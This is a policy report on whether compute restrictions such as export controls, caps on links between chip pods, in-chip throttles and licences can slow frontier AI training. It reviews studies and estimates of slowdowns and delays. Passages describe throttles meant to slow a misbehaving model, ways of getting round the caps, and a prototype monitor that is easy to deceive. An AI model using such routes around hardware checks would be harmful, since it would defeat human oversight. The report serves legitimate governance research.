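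Dally expected the H800 to impose a growing handicap, which would have been a slowdown of this kind. Always selling China chips one generation old would instead keep the lag roughly constant.

### When progress follows compute

The analysis so far has assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume instead that developers need compute to find better algorithms. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

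The model starts from two equations:

$$Y = F(A\,C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The product AC is effective compute, and the function F turns it into a time horizon. The second equation comes from economists' work on how research produces ideas. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when E increases. If β is positive, further improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better.

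Whitfill and colleagues then work with growth rates, written here as g with a subscript. The horizon grows at a rate

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C+g_A)$$

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra effective compute. The second equation means that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can only stay constant if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which requires g_A = (λ/β)g_E. With compute growing as quickly as it has, progress in algorithms should settle to this rate within months. If training and experiments both keep a fixed share of total compute, then

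$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{total}}$$

Time horizons and total compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use almost the same algorithms, so differences between them should come from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, across about four orders of magnitude of compute, and 95% after an adjustment for Meta's use of the same amount of data to train all sizes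 of Llama. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

This test provides modest evidence. It covers only two model families, Llama and Qwen. The researchers measured Llama's horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks. The line also flattens slightly at the top, which would mean that extra compute brings smaller gains in larger models.

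One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and then extends the 2029–2030 growth rate. Under these assumptions, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a model that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

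Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of the model that treats both compute and human researchers as inputs to research. In that version, if staff numbers kept growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The analysis so far assumes that better algorithms come only from the developer's own experiments, but a restricted developer can also use algorithms that others discover. In the model, where λ/β is 0.95, compute contributes only about half of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms contribute the rest. If the restricted developer's compute grew half as fast but it still got all the algorithms, its time horizons would grow 26% more slowly. The model therefore predicts a much weaker effect for export controls than for a worldwide slowdown.

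A constant factor of two is different because it doesn't change the growth rate. If the developer has to find its own algorithms, the model gives the same five-month lag as the simple formula once the reduction in experiments has had its full effect. Fewer experiments leave the developer with worse algorithms, but everything it needs to catch up on also grows faster, and the two effects cancel.

Evidence since 2025 has weakened the argument for strict proportionality. METR's later measurements show horizons doubling much faster than every seven months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has also risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Compute growth has not sped up to match. Either γ has changed or something else, such as better data or a shift of compute towards RL, is now driving progress.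 Compute could still matter a great deal, but forecasts based on the old ratio between the two growth rates are less reliable.

The model also excludes, by assumption, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems would improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depended on adding chips. Some people expect this to happen next. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecasts hold only until it begins, if it ever does.

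### Discoveries that needed few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reaches a very different conclusion. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main phase of training for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted how fast the hardware was.

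Many of these innovations took little computation to develop. The original transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 could now run them in about 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they made the same mathematics more efficient and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, needed a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

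Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit of the total compute used to train GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. A factor of two hardly matters on this measure, because the innovations' compute requirements span several orders of magnitude and few lie that close to any given cap.

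The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5x a year, and hardware speed across the list grew 2.1x a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the roughly 750 H100s allowed under the November 2026 rule would take about 39 days to do 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is well above what most of the innovations on Barnett's list needed, but it could become restrictive within two years.

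### Why the two studies disagree

Barnett estimates how much compute it took to demonstrate each idea that worked and treats every idea as equally important, whereas Whitfill and colleagues relate all the compute a developer uses to how quickly its models improve. Under a cap of eight H100s, a developer could still make half the discoveries on Barnett's list one at a time, but making them all might take far longer, and his method doesn't measure that delay.

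Barnett's totals also leave out everything that failed. He acknowledges this, and adds that many of the papers didn't test their ideas at large scale, so someone had to do that later with more compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D computing outside its final training runs. Part of that paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, but a company that could get the same results from a few chips would have little reason to spend billions. However, Barnett probably overstates how much compute researchers need. They had plenty, and with less they could have run smaller tests or used a smaller cluster for longer.

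Whitfill and colleagues assume, rather than show, that experiments limit progress. Compute and time horizons grew steadily for six years, but so did the number of researchers, their experience and the money spent on data. The historical trend alone can't show whether compute or one of these other factors mattered most.

The two views are easier to reconcile if some ideas can be discovered in small runs but bring much benefit only in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence for this in its work on the transformer. According to Epoch AI's review, the transformer saved a factor of 6.3 in compute over the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 10²³ FLOP, the estimated saving from the transformer and later improvements exceeds a factor of 20,000, though this figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. A developer limited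 to small runs could have discovered the transformer and got very little from it.

Scale also matters for deciding which ideas to keep. Alex Paino, who worked on the main training of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. If so, a developer with half the chips not only trains more slowly but also has less evidence about which ideas to use in its final run, because it can do fewer large tests.

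Epoch AI's review suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. A developer can get some of this progress with little compute by training on the answers of a stronger model, but someone has to train the stronger model first. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute.

### Is research short of compute now?

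Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest recent evidence that developers would use more compute if they had it. The company says that "customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, it kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so using more chips to serve them would have been very profitable. Yet at least two thirds of its computing budget went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic's managers evidently thought that chips were worth more there than in serving customers.

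That is strong evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it doesn't show how much its research would suffer with half the chips. The company may be spending heavily because its competitors do, and some of its experiments may be worth little.

Research labour is also beginning to depend on chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Whitfill and colleagues treat labour as human staff, whose numbers don't depend on chip speed. If agents do a large part of the work, slow chips reduce research labour as well as the number of experiments.

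Some developers hope that AI systems will develop their own successors. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for this, or "closing the loop". If this worked with a fixed stock of chips, a slower developer could keep improving without catching up on hardware. But a lead of a few months could become much more valuable, because the developer ahead would be the first to benefit from faster progress.

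In its review, Epoch AI considers runaway progress of this kind possible but somewhat unlikely, because past software gains relied so heavily on larger training runs. But AI researchers might find improvements that don't need scale, or produce much better training data. Epoch AI suggests testing how a compute shortage affects software progress. The ceiling of 750 H100s could provide a real-world test of this if the US enforces it, though Chinese developers would still have their domestic chips and other developers' ideas.

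## How large must a slowdown be to stop a training run?

A training run on slow chips still finishes eventually, so a control that slows training stops a run only if the run would take too long to be worth starting. A frontier developer's run can usefully last about six months. The slowdown a developer can tolerate within that limit depends on how long the run would normally take and how many extra chips the developer can get.

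### When a delay becomes a block

Suppose a run normally takes t days on N chips, and a restriction makes it take s times as long on the same chips. If the developer can get M chips in total, the run takes s × t × N/M days. It stays feasible as long as this doesn't exceed L, the longest useful run:

$$s \;\le\; \frac{L}{t}\times\frac{M}{N}$$

If L is 180 days and the developer adds no chips, a one-day run is feasible with a slowdown of up to 180x, but a 90-day run is feasible only up to 2x.

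| Slowdown factor | One-day run | 90-day run | Chips needed to finish the 90-day run in 180 days | Time to finish the 90-day run if the developer waits for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days | 180 days | Same number | 6 months (no reason to wait) |
| 10 | 10 days | 2.5 years | 5 times as many | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 100 days | 25 years | 50 times as many | 3.9 years |
| 350 | 350 days | 86 years | 175 times as many | 5.1 years |

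The condition and the table are this report's own calculations and assume linear scaling, meaning that twice as many chips do twice as much work. If every doubling of the chip count multiplied throughput by only 1.86, as Meta's did, finishing the 90-day run in 180 days would take about six times as many chips at a slowdown of 10x, and about 80 times as many at 100x.

The 180-day figure is also uncertain. With the estimates of 4.5 and 8.6 months for the longest useful run, a 90-day run could tolerate a slowdown of 1.5x or 2.9x, respectively. Under either estimate, a twofold slowdown puts a 90-day run near the limit, while a one-day run could tolerate a slowdown of more than 100x.

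Two cases from China show how much the number of chips matters. The H20 would have slowed DeepSeek's 57-day V3 run by up to 6.7x. DeepSeek could have let the run take about three times as long, and if SemiAnalysis is right that it had 30,000 H20s, it had almost 15 times as many chips as the run used, so the run would have stayed feasible up to a slowdown of about 46x. For Meta's Llama run under the November 2026 ceiling of about 750 H100s, the same calculation gives a maximum slowdown of 0.12x. Because that is below one, the ceiling blocks a run of that size even if the chips work at full speed.

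The 25 years in the table exaggerate the delay, because the developer would do better to wait for improved algorithms before starting. If a run would take R years when started today, and R is longer than L, the earliest possible finish is after

$$L\left(1+\ln\frac{R}{L}\right)$$

If a developer's stock of chips is fixed and its algorithms improve 3x a year, L is 10.9 months. Under a hundredfold slowdown, the developer would wait three years, train for 11 months and finish after 3.9 years, as the last column shows. The slowdown therefore blocks today's version of the run, but delays a model of the same quality by less than four years.

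In Rahman's treaty scenario, research slows worldwide and the longest useful run is about two years, so the 90-day run could tolerate a slowdown of 8x instead of 2x. But at 100x, the developer would need about seven years to finish, because better algorithms would arrive more slowly.

### Why training needs faster links than serving

A regulator could slow training by a factor of 100 by making chips' arithmetic 100 times slower, but the chips would then be nearly useless for serving existing models. Proposals for large slowdowns mostly target the links between machines, because training uses those links far more heavily than serving does.

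In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process part of the batch. Each group works out how to adjust every weight. This set of adjustments, called the gradient, is about as large as the model, and the groups have to combine their gradients before the next step. When the same chips serve users, each group can work alone. The questions it receives and the answers it sends back are tiny compared with a gradient.

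In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed using this difference. Their "fixed set" is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but can't easily be linked to any others. Building this limit into the chips requires new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypted links between chips, which could confirm how a cluster is connected and restrict how many chips can join it.

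*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the idea to chips already in use. A data centre would divide its chips into "pods" with fast internal links, and special network equipment would cap the traffic between pods. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm that the equipment was in place without seeing the developer's code, data or weights.

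They calculated how much traffic a pod of 128 H100s would need to train Llama 405B and to serve it. In training, at two bytes per weight, the pod has to send a gradient of about 810 gigabytes at each step and receive the same amount back. A step takes about 6.2 seconds, so training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For serving, they scaled Meta's figure of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips up to 128 chips. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs about 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as serving.

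Different training methods could close most of that gap. Researchers have found ways for groups of chips to exchange updates less often and compress them first. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each method, which lowers the traffic needed for training to 13 megabytes per second. They then suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, which leaves enough bandwidth for serving but is about 100 times too slow for training, even with both methods.

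Ordinary training would be impractical, because exchanging gradients for a single step would take 75 days. Loading Llama's weights onto a pod would take just as long, so the design has to allow short periods of fast transfer, for example once every 48 hours. They also considered dividing the work so that each pod holds some of the model's layers. They calculated that even with a hundredfold saving in communication, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

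Scher and Thiergart describe their cap as an illustration, not a finished proposal. The evidence for the two savings comes from small models and fine-tuning, and multiplying the savings gives only a rough estimate of what a frontier developer could achieve. Still, the cap's target is much more ambitious than that of the 2022 US interconnect threshold. That threshold led Nvidia to cut the H800's interconnect bandwidth by just over half, which probably lengthened runs by 10% to 30%.

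They think governments could have such a system working within two years. It would also be easy to undo, since restoring full speed only requires changing the network equipment. That helps if governments later decide a large run is safe, but it makes it easy for a country to leave the agreement and start training.

### Testing a cap on four chips

In July 2026, MIRI's governance team published a small test of the idea. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the traffic between two connected machines, each with two A100s.

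| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning two small language models | 2–3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Serving text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Video needed less traffic than images because each clip takes a long time to compute. Based on these results, they propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second. All serving stayed below the cap, apart from loading the models at the start, while ordinary training used at least 2,000 times the traffic it would allow. Their monitoring software also easily detected the low-communication run, even though it moved only about 100 gigabytes in total, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the ordinary version.

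The test took few resources, and the paper estimates that a company's engineers could install similar software in a couple of person-weeks. Traffic totals also reveal little about a company's models or customers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as a drawback that a developer could accept the cap and train for longer. This worries them little because they expect any sensible cap to make training far too slow for that to work, and they give 100x as an example. By the condition above, a 100x slowdown would stop a 90-day run unless the developer had an enormous reserve of chips. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin give no measured slowdown for a run under the cap, and 100x may be too high for the limit they propose.

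Their cap of 1 megabyte per second is eight times looser than the one from 2024. If economical training of a Llama-sized model needs 13 megabytes per second, the cap slows it by a factor of 13. Their own measurements give a similar result. The low-communication run sends 100 gigabytes, which would take about 28 hours at the capped speed. The ordinary run moved 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, so it must have lasted about an hour and a half. If the low-communication run normally takes about as long, the cap would slow it roughly 20-fold.

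A 13-fold slowdown would still stretch a 90-day run to more than three years. To finish within 180 days, the developer would need at least 6.5 times as many chips, and probably more, because the extra chips would also have slow links. The cap would therefore stop most long runs, but by a much smaller margin than a 100-fold slowdown would.

The cap may also be hard to keep so low on modern equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 recent chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, which is above their cap. They expect regulators and developers to negotiate a different limit where serving needs more traffic. Raising the limit also lets training run faster.

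### An estimate of 350x

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* starts from a cap of 125 megabytes per second for each pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, a thousand times the cap suggested in 2024. The company says this is at least twice what the heaviest legitimate use would need, but estimates that the design would still slow some training runs by at least 350x, and more likely by 1,000x to 10,000x.

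The estimate is so high partly because it concerns models much larger than today's. Each pod would have just enough memory to serve today's largest models, which Lucid Computing puts at about 6 trillion weights. Training takes more memory per weight than serving, so training a model ten times as large would take up to about 60 times the memory of one pod. The developer would have to spread each copy of the model across dozens of pods and send intermediate results over the capped links for every token. Getting those results to the right place would also be hard, because the design sends incoming requests to pods at random.

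The company's example is a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would normally take 32,000 chips three months. With a slowdown of about 370x, a developer with 720,000 chips would need about four years. The feasibility condition gives the same answer, because using 22 times as many chips reduces the slowdown from 370x to about 16x, and 16 times three months is four years. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the run would use $50 billion to $100 billion worth of computing.

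The design comes from a vendor, and nobody has yet built it or tried to defeat it. The vendor used an AI research tool to produce the appendix with the calculations. The appendix also gives a lower bound of about 140x under more speculative assumptions. All the estimates scale inversely with the cap, so raising it tenfold would reduce 350x to 35x. A model twice as large as those the pods can serve would be slowed less than one ten times as large.

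Compliance would also burden companies that only want to serve users, because their pods could do nothing except run the model. If a model needed to search the web or execute a program, a separate machine would have to do it and send the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing believes most companies could manage this with modest changes, but it would disrupt research that depends on debugging or modifying a model directly on the chips.

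### Throttles inside chips

Ma, Forzani and colleagues study throttles inside the chip that restrict how quickly it can access its own memory. They tested the throttles in a detailed simulation of an A100, using the main calculations that language models perform when they answer a query.

The table converts their results into slowdown factors. Each throttle either cuts a resource to an eighth of its normal level or makes a delay eight times as long. The cache is a small, fast store of data the chip is about to reuse.

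| Throttle | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 5x | 1.03x |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 1.03x | 5x |
| Less data per second from the cache | 2.9x | 1.2x |
| Fewer simultaneous reads of the memory inside each core | 2.7x | 1.2x |
| Slower clock for the network inside the chip | 7.7x | 2.4x |

The two stages respond differently because a model processes the prompt's tokens together but generates its answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache slows it down. During generation, the chip has little other work to do while it waits for data, so longer delays have a larger effect.

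The simulations didn't include training, so nobody knows how far the throttles would slow it. Training processes many tokens at once, as reading a prompt does, so a smaller cache might well affect both similarly. A fivefold slowdown would stretch a 90-day run to 15 months. A developer could cut that to 180 days with 2.5 times as many chips, so this throttle alone would stop the run only if the supply of chips was also limited. Some combinations of throttles slow the chip by more than the product of their separate effects, but most slow it by less because their effects overlap.

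A factor of five is more useful for Ma and colleagues' purpose, which is to slow a running model that may be misbehaving. This would give people time to investigate or force the system to switch to a weaker model. They chose the first four throttles in the table because these mostly avoid slowing other work. In tests with six programs unrelated to language models, the throttles generally had much less effect. They left the slower clock out of their main design because it affects everything on the chip. Each of the four throttles would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, a negligible amount on such a chip.

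A licence could stop a run outright instead of slowing it. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would perform operations only with a valid licence. Like throttling, licensing would require hardware that its owner can't tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem when the owner might be a government.

### Work that the caps would miss

Caps on links don't affect training within a single pod. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes for a pod of 72 GB200s, a run with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's would take a little over four months, which is shorter than the longest useful run. On the older pod of 128 H100s, it would take about two years. Regulators would therefore have to reduce the number of chips in a pod as chips improved, even though large models are more efficient to serve from larger pods. Lucid Computing says its design targets only models larger than those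 the pods serve.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because a model spends much of that training generating text, which the caps are designed to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their limit may not work against it and leave the question to later research. Scher and Thiergart similarly point out that slowing the final training run achieves less if most of the computing goes into producing synthetic data for it.

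This gap depends on how the developer divides its computing between generating text and adjusting weights. Suppose a cap slows weight adjustment by 100x and leaves text generation at full speed. A run that normally spends half its time on each would still take about 50 times as long. Generation would have to take up 99% of the time for the slowdown to fall to 2x. These figures assume the cap affects every adjustment, which may not be true for methods that change only a small part of a model. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, so testing the cap's effect on it is more urgent than testing the effect on ordinary training.

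Better low-communication training could weaken all of the caps. In the calculation for Llama, economical training needs only about 150 times as much traffic as serving. Another hundredfold saving would reduce that to about 1.5 times, and regulators couldn't lower the cap much further without disrupting users. Scher and Thiergart think new methods are unlikely to close the gap completely, but they expect regulators to have to adjust the limits over time.

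The prototype also lacks most of the security it would need. It runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator controls the measurements it reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say this makes it trivial to deceive, and suggest using it for now to build confidence within one country. A treaty between rivals would need secure hardware and inspections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that four chips and small models don't represent a production cluster well.

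Many of a developer's experiments would also be unaffected by the caps, because they are small enough to run inside one pod. Slower chips would delay both this research and the final run, whereas a cap on links could block the final run but leave much of the research at full speed. The developer could then keep improving its algorithms, and those improvements reduce the wait at a hundredfold slowdown from 25 years to about four.

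## How much delay is enough, and for what purpose?

A control that can't block a training run may still be useful, because some policies only require that a developer finish later. Sastry and colleagues write that governing computing power can help policymakers see who is developing AI, enforce rules against reckless or malicious development, and influence which systems get built, when, and by whom. Slowing a developer mainly serves the last of these. How much delay a government needs depends on whether it wants to keep a lead over a rival, limit how widely a rival can use AI, gain time for safety research, or make sure nobody breaks an agreement not to train.

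### Measuring a delay in capability

Time horizons give a rough scale for comparing delays. If horizons double every T days, a developer whose whole programme runs d days late has a horizon shorter by a factor of

$$2^{d/T}$$

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 14 days | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 6 weeks | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
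| 90 days | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 1 year | 3.3x | 8x | 17x |

The columns span the published estimates. METR estimated seven months for 2019 to 2025, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each estimated about four months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still used seven months for software and five for cybersecurity.

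METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models reached in spring 2026, so nobody knows which column fits the end of the year. Some evidence supports the faster columns. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

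If the length of task that models can complete (their time horizon) doubles every four months, a day's delay is too small for any test to detect, but a year's delay is the difference between a model that can complete 16-hour tasks and one that can complete two-hour tasks. The same delay creates a larger gap when progress is faster. A developer that permanently loses half its throughput falls about five months behind, so its models' time horizon is shorter by a factor of 1.7 if horizons double every seven months, 2.4 if they double every four, and 3.4 if they double every 89 days.

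This scale applies only when all of a developer's work is delayed by the same amount. Delaying a single run sets a developer back much less, as Anthropic's latest delay illustrates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next models in November but will now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the main run, before reinforcement learning and other refinements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

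Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, modelled the same six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Though very different, the two judgements are compatible, because a company delayed by six weeks can lose its place in a close race even if the date at which someone builds a dangerous system hardly changes.

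### Keeping a lead over a rival

American officials state this aim most openly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the US only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei puts the lead at six to 12 months.

Nobody seems to know how large the US lead over China should be. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that none of them had a clear answer, and she concludes from the policies they favoured that they wanted the lead to be as large as possible. She argues that this comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements of its models, so a larger lead might not make anyone in Washington more willing to slow down.

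Without a target for how long a delay should be, it can only be compared with existing leads. A lasting twofold slowdown puts a developer three to five months behind, depending on whether it can use its rivals' algorithms. That lag is as large as the usual gap between leading American companies and makes up a substantial part of the American lead over China, so a factor of two clearly matters if every month counts. The slowdown has to last, though, because a developer that finishes one run three months late and then returns to full speed can regain its position with the next model.

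The actual gap between the US and China suggests a smaller effect. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, or four halvings, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Even if chips explained the whole lag, each halving would have set China back only about 1.6 months. This estimate is crude because the ratio is today's, and China trained its current models earlier.

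The lag is so short partly because Chinese developers learn from American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the US closely, compared with six to seven now. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. Drafting includes training on American models' answers, copying proven methods and stealing secrets. If the estimate is right, ending all of it would set China back by about seven months, more than another halving of its compute would. That would be very hard, since many ideas spread through published papers and conversation.

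The same reasoning applies to how much the US would lose by slowing itself down. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than one might expect. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

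### Denying wide use of AI

A government may care more about how much a rival's economy or armed forces can use AI than about when the rival finishes its best model. The US government cited military use as one of its reasons for the October 2022 controls. If the aim is to limit a rival's use of AI, delay is the wrong measure, because a country that gets a model two months late can still run it everywhere afterwards. With half as many chips, it could run only half as many copies for as long as the shortage lasted.

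Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development and deployment between countries as a possible use of compute governance, but in their summary they don't say how large a shift would be worthwhile. The effect of doubling training time depends on whether the aim is to limit a rival's absolute use of AI or its use relative to others.

Suppose a country's chips can handle 100 million tasks a day, and a restriction cuts this to 50 million. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects better algorithms and cheaper computing to make a given capability about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. At that rate, the country could handle 100 million tasks of the same quality again after about 3.6 months. But an unrestricted country would benefit from the same savings and could still handle twice as many. Halving a country's capacity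 therefore only briefly delays it in reaching a fixed amount of use, but leaves it at a lasting disadvantage to unrestricted countries.

That disadvantage would affect ordinary businesses more than the military, because a government can give military work priority when chips are scarce. Some military systems also need very little compute. Sastry and colleagues say that small, specialised military models probably require approaches beyond compute governance, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from such governance.

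The kind of slowdown also matters. The H20's slow arithmetic hampered training models but not running them for users, so it did nothing to prevent their wide use. A cap on the number of chips would have affected both training and use.

### Gaining time for safety work

Several people and groups want slower progress so that safety research can catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives one of the few explicit figures. Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers use the time to advance alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

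According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, an open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because researchers had no good use for the delay. The models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, which makes them worth studying. If he is right, a six-month delay in 2026 would help safety research more than one in 2023, but companies could still waste it by spending the whole time preparing larger runs.

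The 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* letter is more cautious. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't specify when to slow down or by how much.

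Companies have so far tried much shorter delays than Amodei's year or two. OpenAI paused training of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in August 2026. Besides its six-week delay, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day delays would total 12 weeks.

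Lifland is less dismissive. Using his model, he estimates that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least initially. Lifland estimates that this would delay research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are highly uncertain, and the second assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. White-collar automation is delayed longer because the delays accumulate over successive models.

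Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group's plan for an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would pause frontier development for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*.

The next table converts these delays into lasting losses of compute, assuming that all frontier developers lose the same share and that their compute would otherwise grow 5x a year. A delay of t years then corresponds to a reduction in compute by a factor of 5^t.

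| Delay to the whole field | Lasting loss of compute with the same effect |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.06x |
| 6 weeks | 1.2x |
| 6 months, as in the 2023 letter | 2.2x |
| 1 year, Amodei's lower figure | 5x |
| 2 years, his upper figure | 25x |
| 5 years, as an example of "many years" | About 3,000x |

Halving everyone's compute gives a delay of five months, slightly shorter than the pause requested in the 2023 letter and less than half of Amodei's lower figure. If compute growth slowed to 2.5x a year, the same halving would give nine months, which is arguably close to what Amodei wants.

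Slowing growth could achieve more. Suppose critical capabilities are a year away at the current pace. Halving the rate of progress would add another year. Freezing the size of the largest runs while algorithms kept improving 3x a year would add about a year and a half, since effective compute would grow 3x a year instead of 15x. The delay might be longer, because a freeze would probably slow the discovery of algorithms too.

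AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes cutting the compute used to improve capabilities by much more than half. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so the cut for a similar company would be roughly tenfold. Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from automating AI research with models less than nine months old.

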